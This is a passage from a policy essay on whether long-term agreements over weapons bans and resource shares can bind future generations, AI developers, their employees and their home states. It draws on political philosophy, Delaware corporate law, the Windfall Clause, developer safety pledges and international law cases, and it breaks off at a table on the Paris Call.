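Silence is therefore some evidence of consent if people can leave or can repeal the agreement. A permanent agreement under a perfect guarantor removes the power to repeal, at least for A acting alone, and may also remove the power to leave. People who dislike the terms can move to a country that never signed, if one exists. If every state has signed, or if A and B have divided everything within reach, people who object have nowhere to go, like Hume's passenger.

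Some philosophers doubt that the dead can rule the living. Ludvig Beckman points out that only people alive in the future can enforce a law then, so old laws last only as long as living officials keep applying them. Still, officials often do carry out the instructions of dead lawmakers, and they may have very strong reasons not to stop. But they can choose to stop, which a perfect guarantor would never do.

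Michael Otsuka has tried to describe conditions under which tacit consent would be genuine. As a left-libertarian, he thinks people fully own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources. In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) holds that a government has authority only over people who have each given free, rational and informed consent. To answer Hume, he would let anyone acquire land outside every state's jurisdiction, or secede with their own plot if no such land is left. He admits that life alone on a plot is a poor alternative for most people, so he also wants there to be many small societies of different kinds and for everyone to have enough wealth to move between them.

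A and B could meet some of these conditions by leaving territory outside the agreement and paying for people to move there. They could not safely exempt those people from the weapons ban, because a settlement free to build the weapons would threaten everyone else. Later people could therefore have a real choice about the resource terms, but not about the ban. Anyone who requires each person's actual consent, as Otsuka does, has to conclude that the ban has no authority over people who reject it, and any justification for the ban has to rest on what it prevents.

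A guarantor could at least solve Madison's practical problem by explaining the terms to every person at 21, asking whether they agree and recording the answer. That would be better evidence of consent than silence. But if people who say no remain bound, their answers have no effect. The answers would have some force if the founders agreed to reopen the resource terms once most living adults had said no.

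### A people that outlives its members

Otsuka looks for consent from each individual. On another view, the party to the agreement is a people that continues as its members change, much as a state remains the same legal person when its government changes. Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because its purposes take many generations to achieve. Burke's view doesn't clearly favour permanent terms, because it would make the unborn partners in a contract that other partners wrote without them.

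The philosopher Janna Thompson argues that the living may make some demands on those who come after them. Most people care about things that will outlast them, such as their children, their reputations and the causes they worked for, and she thinks such concerns are central to a meaningful life. People can pursue them with confidence only if they can rely on their successors, for example not to spread malicious lies about them. Her test for a demand is whether the people making it would accept the same demand from their own predecessors. For example, I can't require my grandchildren to keep my religion, because I would not have accepted that from my grandparents.

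Thompson extends this to states, arguing that they should respect each other as communities that last for generations and keep their long-term agreements unless there is a good moral reason not to. If one generation breaks a promise and makes no amends, the next inherits the duty to make them. This supports a strong presumption that A's later citizens must honour its agreement. But the duty doesn't apply when they have a good moral reason to break the agreement, so it doesn't support a guarantor that would enforce it regardless.

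Treating a people as a single party also helps with the non-identity problem. An agreement this large would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people alive in two centuries would not have existed without it. It is hard for those people to complain that it left them worse off. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, avoids this problem by assigning duties to a people as an intergenerational group, whose identity does not depend on which individuals are born. A's people can then be worse off under the agreement even if no particular citizen is.

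Living people can lose their say in a group that spans generations. *Sovereignty across living generations* (Gosseries, 2025) defends a "serial" view of democratic legitimacy, in which each generation is sovereign in its turn, against the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's "sequential" view, which gives more weight to the people as a whole over time. If nearly all of A's living citizens want to end the agreement, the serial view counts that as A's will, while the sequential view allows the guarantor to reply that A is more than its living citizens. A guarantor that may give this reply can overrule any majority, so it should need a very good reason to do so.

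Another option is to treat benefits and burdens differently. People can leave future generations a clean river without their consent, but must justify any burden they leave them. The rules on states outside a treaty distinguish rights from duties in a similar way. Jefferson compared generations to independent nations, which would give future people the same protection.

The agreement between A and B combines peace with payments, so A's later citizens cannot accept the peace and refuse the payments. Madison's rule suggests comparing the whole agreement with what they would have had without it. In the earlier example, A gives B 3,000 units a year. This is a good deal if it prevents a war, but a bad one if, three centuries later, B would not attack even without the agreement. The guarantor would have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, and that estimate would become less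 reliable every year. Both A and B would also have reasons to dispute it.

### Bans, shares and voting rules

These arguments give the strongest support for binding later people to a ban on weapons that could destroy a civilisation. Jefferson's own principle supports such a ban. Someone with a usufruct may use the land but not ruin it, and a generation that makes the earth uninhabitable takes it from everyone who would have come later. The ban also treats each generation alike, because everyone in it gives up the chance to build the weapons and is protected from contemporaries building them.

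Bans can still go wrong, because they often restrict research as well as weapons. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant considered clergymen who swear to keep a creed unchanged for ever and hold their people to it. He thought such a contract void, even if the most solemn peace treaties confirmed it, because one age may not prevent the next from enlarging its knowledge or correcting its errors. He thought a people could impose such a law on itself only briefly, to keep order while it waited for something better, and only if scholars remained free to criticise the arrangement in print.

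By Kant's standard, a permanent ban on building a weapon is much easier to defend than a permanent ban on studying the science behind it. The limits on AI training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty fall between the two, since a large training run can be both an experiment and a danger. Kant's conditions would allow such limits for a fixed period if people could openly debate whether they were still needed. Even a ban on using a technology can become harmful, as a rule against nuclear explosives in space would if an explosion were the only way to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

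Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a much clearer violation. An institution that wanted to keep its values from drifting could prevent all reasoning that might change them, even if this stopped progress in philosophy. The people living under it might never learn that its founders had made a mistake. No benefit to the founders could justify that, and a guarantor should refuse to enforce any term that requires it.

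A permanent division of resources has a much weaker claim to bind later generations. Jefferson would let the founders divide the use of the earth during their lifetimes but not bequeath it. Madison made an exception for improvements, but signing a treaty does not improve a distant asteroid, so his exception doesn't cover most of what A and B want to divide. The founders deserve some return for providing peace, but hardly all the resources within reach forever.

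Population growth creates another difficulty. Otsuka allows people to take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally good share. A population that grows by 1% a year will be more than a thousand times as large after 700 years, but the founders cannot know whether theirs will grow that much, so they cannot work out what an equal share is. Waiting for everyone's consent would not help, since the unborn cannot give it. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* rejects a related view, that people own all natural resources jointly and may take them only with collective consent, partly because owning yourself means little if you need permission to use anything else.

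The founders can reasonably claim only the use of resources for a limited time, leaving later people to divide the rest. The ban would have to stay in force while those later people bargained.

Rules about how later people make decisions are harder to judge, because some give later people power and others take it away. *Constitutions and Future Generations* notes that constitutional guarantees can protect later generations from earlier ones, but that relying on them more also threatens later generations' sovereignty. Forethought suggests that an institution might be open to change only from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This fits well with a rule that A must hold free elections, but not with a rule that A may never change its voting system.

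Even majority rule depends on who may vote. In Kant's Prussia, the law treated women of any age as needing a guardian, and Jefferson, who wrote about the rights of the living, held hundreds of people in slavery. If a guarantor had locked in either society's idea of a full citizen, most adults would have remained excluded from even a faithfully conducted majority vote. The agreement's founders should let later generations extend the vote but make it very hard to take away.

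### If people live much longer

If shares should last for about a generation, we can use Jefferson's method to estimate roughly how long that is today. Suppose births are steady and everyone dies at exactly age L. The adults' ages are then spread evenly between 21 and L, and half of the adults will be dead in (L − 21)/2 years. If L is 55, as in Jefferson's simplified example, this gives 17 years, close to the 18 years and 8 months he got from Buffon's table. If L is 80, it gives about 30 years. A rough calculation from recent American life tables, in which a 21-year-old can expect to live a little under 60 more years, also gives about 30.

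| Assumed lifespan | Years until half of today's adults are dead |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies at 55 | 17 |
| Everyone dies at 80 | 29.5 |
| Everyone dies at 120 | 49.5 |
| Everyone dies at 1,000 | 489.5 |
| Nobody ages, but 1 person in 1,000 dies by accident each year | 693 |

Forethought thinks medical progress, perhaps with the help of AI, could eliminate ageing. Jefferson's rule would then let the founders bind everyone for centuries, and if nobody died, it would set no limit. That seems wrong, because people would still be coming of age under terms they never accepted. The rule depends on deaths only because, in a population of steady size, the original adults become a minority when half of them have died.

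If people live long lives, a better rule would be for the terms to lapse once people who came of age after the signing outnumber those who were adults at the time. With no deaths, the terms would lapse after about 70 years if the adult population grew by 1% a year, and after about 23 years if it grew by 3%. With no growth, they would never lapse, but there would also be no newcomers to protect.

Renewing an agreement by vote protects newcomers poorly when the population grows slowly. If nobody dies and the adult population grows by 0.1% a year, newcomers will be a minority for almost 700 years. Throughout that time, the founders could outvote them and would have a strong incentive to renew terms that favoured founders. Newcomers would need a right to some share of resources that did not depend on winning a vote.

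### Guardians for people who do not exist yet

Founders who don't want to rely only on their own judgement of what is fair could appoint someone to speak for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future. But such offices can be weak. Israel appointed a commissioner in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended, and Hungary reduced its independent ombudsman for future generations to a deputy's post. A guarantor could prevent this by enforcing an agreement to keep the office.

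Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, argues that most proposals for institutions of this kind would only slightly restrict what later generations may decide, and would share real influence between generations more fairly. But signing a permanent agreement for people who can't object takes much more authority than advising a parliament. An agent's authority normally comes from the person it acts for. A child's guardian gets authority from the law instead, but answers to a court, and in many countries the child can cancel some contracts on growing up. If A and B appointed a guardian for people not yet born, the guardian would owe its position to the other parties to the agreement.

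The guardian would also represent people whose interests conflict with each other. People a century from now might want to use up a resource that people in ten thousand years will need. The later group may be far larger, so a guardian who considered only the number of people on each side could demand almost unlimited sacrifices from everyone who lived earlier.

The agreement will help to shape what future people think of it. This makes their opinions less useful as a guide for a superintelligent guardian, even though the guardian might predict them quite accurately. If A's schools teach every child that the founders' terms are sacred, most of A's adults will probably approve of them. Kant complained that guardians make their wards afraid to walk alone and then cite that fear as proof that they need guarding. A superintelligent guardian should instead ask what people would think of the agreement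 if they had been free to hear the objections and had seen other arrangements tried.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes a more modest task for guardians in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). The living would act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep control over their own decisions. Such a trustee would object to terms that left people in 2300 unable to choose, without having to guess whether they will prefer asteroids or forests.

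A guardian's objection is therefore more useful than its consent. An objection can expose an unfair term while the founders can still change it, but consent gives the founders no new authority over future people, who never chose the guardian. The founders could treat a guardian's signature like that of an unauthorised envoy, which has no legal effect until the state confirms it. The weapons ban would apply from the start, since a gap in it could be fatal. The resource terms would be provisional, and would lapse unless people who came of age after the signing confirmed them once they formed a majority. A and B would each know that the other's descendants might refuse, so both would bargain harder over the early years.

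## Can an AI developer bind itself, its successors and its employees?

Unlike people not yet born, developer D could sign the agreement with A and B, and a company can last as long as a state. But D's owners could sell it next year, its directors could close it, and the researchers who make it worth dealing with could resign at a few weeks' notice.

### How a company gives its word

D is a legal person separate from its shareholders and staff, so if D breaks a contract, A and B can normally claim only D's own assets.

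An officer has actual authority to sign if the company's rules or its board gave it to her. She has apparent authority if the company led outsiders to reasonably believe she could sign, for instance by making her chief executive and honouring contracts she had signed before. D is then bound by the contract even if the board had privately told her not to sign it. The treaty rule on private limits to a representative's authority is similar.

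Apparent authority rarely extends beyond ordinary business. A chief executive can order computer chips, but A and B would be careless to accept her signature alone on a permanent share of everything D will ever earn. They should ask for a resolution of D's board, and perhaps a shareholder vote, which Delaware law already requires before a company sells substantially all its assets. (Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware.)

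A company can also breach an agreement through an officer's actions. In a dispute over the board of Alphonso Inc., the Delaware Court of Chancery held that an interim chief executive had acted for the company when dismissing staff. The dismissals breached the company's duty to use reasonable efforts under a stockholders' agreement, so the court let founders who worked at the company choose directors even though they hadn't met an agreed condition.

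Directors have to act in the company's interest, which limits what they may give away. Delaware courts mostly defer to them under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. D's directors could probably defend the agreement with A and B because D gets something in return, but a promise to give money away is harder to defend.

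### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) analysed such a promise. Before an AI firm had a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, it would commit itself to donating part of any it earned. An earlier, shorter version by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed donation rates that work like income tax brackets.

| Part of the firm's annual profit, measured against world output | Share of that part the firm donates |
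|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world produced $268 trillion a year and the firm made $5 trillion in profit, the firm would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10%. If its profit were $10 trillion, it would owe almost 15%. Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable and have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, which is 10% of income, as a guide. A shareholder could therefore argue that the directors had no right to promise so much.

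O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signs. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would cost about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but that did not make the grant excessive at the time.

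This defence weakens as the windfall gets closer. If a firm had a 20% chance of owing the same sum, starting ten years after signing, the cost calculated the same way would be about $340 billion. Few boards could call that a modest gift. Directors of the firms most likely to earn a windfall would therefore now find the clause hardest to justify, at least as a donation.

If a firm signed early, its shareholders probably couldn't stop the payments later. They would normally have three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts treat later payments as performance of the old contract, not as new wrongs. A court asked to block the payments would also weigh the harm to the innocent charity or fund on the other side of the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. *England & Wales & Windfalls* examines the clause under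 English law and raises no concern that signing would breach directors' duties.

Making the firm pay may be harder than getting a valid signature. According to *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an English court would award damages for a lost windfall only if the windfall was more than "remote speculation" when the firm broke its promise. A sceptical judge might consider a windfall remote speculation even a year before it arrived. The firm could then pay a small sum, or nothing, and keep the rest. The directors can most easily defend signing the clause while a windfall looks unlikely, but a court that thinks it was still unlikely at the time of the breach will award little.

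The two analyses also disagree about asset sales. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm gains nothing by selling its AI to a company not bound by the clause, because the price counts as profit and the firm owes a share of it. This argument holds if the buyer pays full value and the same rate applies. Under the proposed brackets, however, a firm that sold early for $1 trillion would owe only about $7 billion. Its shareholders could take payment in the buyer's shares and keep their claim on later profits. If the buyer had acted in good faith, an English court would not undo the sale.

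A guarantor could make breach unprofitable by estimating the lost windfall more accurately than a judge would and collecting what the firm owed. But it would still have no claim on an innocent buyer, so the contract would have to forbid the firm to transfer its AI to anyone who hadn't first accepted the clause, and the guarantor would have to stop a forbidden sale before it went through.

No leading developer appears to have adopted the clause, but some have made looser commitments. In 2023 OpenAI still capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the excess went to its nonprofit parent, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the October 2025 restructuring ended the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake worth $130 billion.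 OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. A later board cannot quietly drop that promise, because it was made to officials outside the company. The nonprofit can also halt a release, but its board is almost identical to the company's.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, unlike the recipients under the Windfall Clause. Unless the fund's rules give an outsider the right to sue, Anthropic would be on both sides of the promise and could release itself.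 Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the company plans to publish details of the fund's governance. A guarantor should wait for those details before treating the pledge as an agreement.

### Sales, mergers and bankruptcy

What happens to D's promises when D changes depends on the form of the change. Under American law the usual results are these:

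| Event | What happens to D's promises |
|---|---|
| A new owner buys D's shares | D is the same legal person and still owes everything |
| D merges into another company | The surviving company takes over D's obligations |
| D sells its models and computers | D still owes everything, and the buyer owes only what it agrees to take on |
| D dissolves | D must pay or provide for its debts, after which nobody is left to perform |
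| D goes bankrupt | D can reject unfinished contracts if the court approves |

After a share sale, the new owners inherit D's contracts, but they can replace the board and reverse any policy that D never put in a contract. Sellers can ask for promises before they give up control. Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 only after Google agreed to an independent ethics board, though Vox says it is debatable how much power the board had in practice.

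An asset sale leaves a much larger gap. D could sell its models to company E and remain bound by an agreement it can no longer carry out or break. Courts can hold E responsible if the sale was a fraud or if E is really D under another name, but an ordinary buyer takes the models free of D's promises. A and B could close the gap much as they would for land, by requiring any buyer to accept the weapons ban before D hands over a model.

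Only bankruptcy lets D break a contract without paying full damages. When a bankrupt firm rejects a contract, the law treats this as a breach, and the other side can claim damages alongside the unpaid suppliers and lenders. If D owes A and B 100 units and can pay 20% of its debts, A and B get 20. A guarantor that insisted on the full 100 would be taking the other 80 from creditors who never signed the agreement, so it should follow the bankruptcy court on D's payments. It should still enforce the ban, because those creditors have no good claim to the proceeds from selling a banned weapon.

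Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, is an example of what can happen to a company's promises in such a sale. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. A new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the December auction with an offer of just over $32 million, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Existing users' accounts and data would pass to the buyer with the platform, except for accounts belonging to under-18s.

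The dispute is about a different promise, Character.AI's statement in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the proposed contract would not make the buyer keep the company's privacy commitments or honour requests to delete data. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* also reports their complaint that the bidder was one day old when Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid, and that the contract named none of the bidder's investors.

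Character.AI answered that it was not selling data to a data buyer, since Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform. This answer describes the buyer's plans but doesn't address the states' question about its obligations. The court has appointed an ombudsman to review users' privacy, according to Townhall's *Data Privacy Nightmare* (2026), and will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The states want the court at least to exclude the most sensitive data from the sale and set conditions to protect users, as Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) explains.

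The commitments that passed to the buyer without dispute were the ones that made the platform worth buying. The disputed ones would restrict what the buyer could do with the platform, and A and B should expect the same pattern with D's promises. Such restrictions can still be in place after a bankruptcy. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale of its customers' DNA data. A nonprofit set up by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki then won a second auction and agreed to honour the old privacy safeguards, as Ruwitch (2025) reported in *The legal battle over the fate of 23andMe's DNA data*. The promise survived because the new owner adopted it, under pressure from the states and the ombudsman.

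### A safety promise its author could rewrite

A developer can drop a commitment even without new owners. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, originally required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. The company instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to let outside experts review its risk reports.

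The roadmap goals are closer to forecasts than to promises. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards that would match all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and finished in October 2026. The goals can therefore be substantive, but Anthropic may change them as long as it records the change.

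Anthropic said that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. The two hostile neighbours had the same problem, and a guarantor that held every developer to the same pause would remove that reason for abandoning it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old approach as tying themselves to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination harder.

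O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if its maker should have expected others to rely on it and they did. It would be hard to base such a claim on a company policy that had already been revised several times. A guarantor should be just as reluctant to enforce such policies, since developers would stop publishing them if every sentence became permanent. It should enforce a pause only if the developer had promised it to someone who could refuse to release the developer from that promise.

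On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did so voluntarily, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause training. The decision may do a lot of good, but a rival considering whether to slow down too would want to know what stops Anthropic from reversing it.

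### What employees owe

D's employees do not become parties to its agreement with A and B. D can tell them what to work on and will usually have to answer for what they do in their jobs, but they can still disagree with D about what it should promise. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

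OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were unnamed and may not be typical, so the report cannot show how widespread the dissent is. But it is good evidence that A and B cannot infer from a chief executive's signature what the staff would agree to.

Employees are bound mainly by their own contracts, which can assign inventions to D, require a notice period and forbid certain work during employment. A guarantor could enforce these terms, but it couldn't use the contract to make anyone stay at D. Courts don't order people to keep working for an employer, and a guarantor that did would be imposing forced labour.

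Confidentiality terms last longer. A former researcher may not give a new employer D's secret training methods or model weights. She may use the general skill she acquired at D, which is much of what makes a good researcher valuable. A guarantor could distinguish a stolen file from an independent rediscovery better than a court can, but the distinction between a secret and a skill would remain unclear.

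Strictly enforcing every confidentiality clause would also silence the people best placed to report that D was cheating. American law already protects some confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials. The agreement should go further and let any employee of D tell the guarantor about a possible breach, whatever their contract says.

Non-compete terms, which bar people from joining or founding a rival for a time, would help A and B most if they were reliable. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all of them against employees. English courts enforce them only as far as they reasonably protect the employer's business, and Chinese law limits them to two years and requires the employer to pay for them. A guarantor should apply these limits even where the contract ignores them. California does allow someone who sells their stake in a business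 to make a binding promise not to compete with the buyer. This exception could cover founders who sell their stakes, but not staff who have no stake to sell.

A collective agreement can bind people who voted against it. In the United States, a union that wins a majority in a group of workers represents all of them, so dissenters get the same terms as supporters. Its authority resembles a government's, but covers only people's terms of work, and only while they hold the job. The law excludes managers and supervisors, who at an AI developer might include many of the people who matter most. A company that takes over the business and hires most of the old staff generally has to bargain with their union, but is not bound by the old agreement unless it accepts it.

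Such an agreement might be more useful for binding D than for binding its workers. D could promise its staff that it would not train a model above a certain size until an independent safety review had approved it. Anthropic's old pause commitment had no counterparty who could insist on it. Here the employees could insist, they would know from the inside whether D was complying, and a guarantor could act on their complaint. But they might agree to weaken the rule in return for higher pay, so A and B would want a say in any change.

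### If D's researchers start again

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* reports that Character.AI lost its core team to Google before it went bankrupt. D could also lose key people soon after it signs.

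Suppose D has promised A and B a fifth of its output and would have produced 1,000 units a year. Its best researchers resign and found company E, which takes over 700 units of that annual output. D now produces 300 units and pays A and B 60 instead of 200. D has broken no promise, because it never promised to keep its staff or maintain its output. E owes nothing under D's agreement, so its founders and investors have an extra 140 units to divide. The researchers might leave only for that gain, or because they sincerely disagree with D about safety. In either case, A and B lose 140 units a year.

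A fixed payment would not solve this. If D owed 200 units whatever it earned, it would have to hand over two thirds of its remaining 300 and might end up in a bankruptcy court. D's promise not to build the banned weapons has a similar gap, since it doesn't stop E from building them. (A's own promise might, if A enforces it against companies on its territory.)

A and B could ask the few dozen people whose departure would matter most to sign the ban personally. If A had also outlawed the weapons, even California should allow this, because the promise would not keep anyone out of a lawful trade. Asking the same people for a fifth of whatever they earn at any future company would be much harder to defend. A and B could instead copy the "key person" clauses that some investment funds use, which let investors suspend their commitments if named managers leave. This would at least let A and B reopen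 the terms before D's share dwindled.

How much A and B lose when researchers leave D also depends on how much of the research D's own models do. Researchers who resign take their skills with them, but they have no right to take the models. If the models do most of the research, A and B lose little when the staff leave, provided that D cannot sell the models to the company its former staff have founded.

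## Can a company commit its country, or sign as an equal of states?

Suppose D's chief executive visits B and promises its premier that no AI system from A will ever help to design the banned weapons. She can make that promise for D's own models, but it does not bind A's army or the other developers in A, because a company cannot bind its home country unless that country has authorized it to. Nor can D normally conclude a treaty in its own right. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only agreements between states. It does not rule out agreements with other "subjects of international law", but lawyers have mostly taken that to mean bodies such as the United Nations, not businesses.

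### An oil concession in court

In 1932 Persia, now Iran, cancelled an oil concession held by the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which was mostly owned by the British government. Britain complained to the League of Nations and helped to negotiate a new contract, which settled the dispute in 1933 and let the company extract oil for sixty years. Britain sued Iran when it nationalised its oil industry in 1951.

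Iran had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only for disputes about certain treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), the Court rejected this argument by nine votes to five, with the British judge in the majority. The concession set out what Iran and the company owed each other. It did not regulate anything between the two governments, and Britain was not a party to it.

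The rule also meant that Iran could not have demanded from Britain what the company owed. If D agrees to supply B with AI models and then fails to, B has a claim against D but not against A. Britain's majority ownership of the oil company and diplomatic help did not make the company's contract a British treaty. Close relations between A and D would likewise not make D's contracts A's treaties.

The Court ruled that it could not hear the case, so it never decided whether Iran had wronged the company. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister the following year, and in 1954 the company received 40% of a new consortium that took over the oilfields. A guarantor that held states to a ban on force would prevent such interventions, so companies and their home governments would have more reason to want the contracts themselves enforced.

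### Companies that made treaties

States have sometimes given companies the authority that D lacks. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 let it make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the Dutch government, build forts and raise soldiers. The English East India Company acquired similar powers, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The statute that transferred the company's rule of India to the British Crown in 1858 made the company's treaties binding on the Crown.

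In the *Island of Palmas* award (1928), the arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, held that the Dutch company's acts in acquiring and governing territory counted as acts of the Dutch state, because the state had given it public powers for that purpose. The United States claimed a small island south of the Philippines because Spain had ceded the Philippines to it. The Netherlands relied on a long history of authority there, which had begun with the company's agreements with local princes. Huber decided for the Netherlands.

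A could do something similar today by giving D's chief executive "full powers", a document authorizing her to sign a treaty for A. Her authority would come from that document, not from D's size. B should ask to see it, and A should be wary of issuing it, since she would be negotiating for A while D paid her salary.

Huber also held that the company's agreements with the princes were not treaties, because European states did not recognise the princes' peoples as members of the community of nations. A trading company could therefore act as a state, but the princes who governed these peoples could not. The law on who counted as a party had followed power and prejudice quite closely, which is a reason for caution about proposals to let power settle the question again.

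### A state's promise to a company

A contract with a company can legally bind a state, even though the company is not the state's equal. Libya granted two American oil companies fourteen concessions in the 1950s and 1960s and promised not to change the companies' rights without their consent, but it nationalised the business in 1973 and 1974. The companies took the dispute to arbitration under the contracts, and Libya refused to take part. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy ruled that international law governed the contracts, that a sovereign state can bind itself to a private company, and that Libya had to carry out its side of the contracts.

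Dupuy held that a company in this position has only a limited international capacity, enough to claim the rights its contract gives it, and he did not call the contracts treaties. Libya and the companies settled soon afterwards for oil worth about $152 million. The award remains unusual because arbitrators in two other cases about Libya's nationalisations declined to order performance and gave the companies damages instead.

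Foreign companies now sue states under investment treaties more often than they used to. States made those treaties and can end them, so the companies have a right to bring claims but no say over the rules.

A and B can therefore owe D real obligations under a contract. If they promise D a payment for opening its laboratories to inspectors, the guarantor can make them pay. But the kind of clause that Libya signed would be dangerous. Suppose A promises never to change the rules under which D operates, and ten years later its legislature wants stricter safety tests. Libya could break its promise and bargain over the price, but if the guarantor ordered performance, A would need D's permission to regulate D. The parties should therefore limit any such clause to payment and property, and leave A free to pass safety laws that apply to every developer.

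### When a state answers for a company

Although D cannot commit A, A may have to answer for what D does. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which some writers would extend to AI agents, cover private companies in three situations. Under article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's when the company is using governmental powers that the law gave it, as when a private firm runs a prison. Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under article 11, a state becomes responsible for conduct that it later adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government did this by endorsing the occupation and keeping it going.

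Under Article 8, funding and equipping a group does not by itself make a state responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which the abuses happened. Likewise, A could be D's largest customer and pay for D's data centres without being responsible for a weapon that D decided to build.

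The *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) is much stricter. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States wanted to let them in. As a compromise, Article VI allows companies to operate there but makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, including private ones. The appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. On the usual reading, a state answers for a private breach of the treaty as it would for its own.

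The difference matters most when a company acts on its own initiative.

| How D comes to build a banned weapon | A's position under the general rules | A's position under a rule like article VI |
|---|---|---|
| A orders it | A answers for the weapon | A answers for the weapon |
| D is using public powers that A's law gave it | A answers for the weapon | A answers for the weapon |
| D builds it alone, and A then adopts the project | A answers for the weapon | A answers for the weapon |
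| D builds it secretly, and A was careless | A answers at most for failing to prevent it | A answers for the weapon |
| D builds it secretly, and A took every reasonable care | A has probably broken no duty | A answers for the weapon |

B should insist on the stricter rule, because A can license D, inspect it and close it down, while B can do none of those things on A's territory. The rule would also cover a company founded in A by D's former researchers, even though it had signed nothing. The guarantor could make A pay for the harm in every case but, as with A's own AI agents, penalise A only for breaches it ordered or carelessly allowed.

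The stricter rule has a gap when a company has ties to several countries. D might have its headquarters in A, its servers in C and its legal seat on an island with no AI inspectors. The Outer Space Treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. An AI agreement would need to define it, perhaps by making every party responsible for any developer that it hosts, incorporates or supplies with large amounts of computing power.

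None of this lets D sign for A. Attribution makes A responsible for D's conduct if that conduct breaks a promise A made. If D breaks a promise that only D made, A normally has not broken any promise.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The text, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives its signatories different tasks.

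| Signatories | Main commitments |
|---|---|
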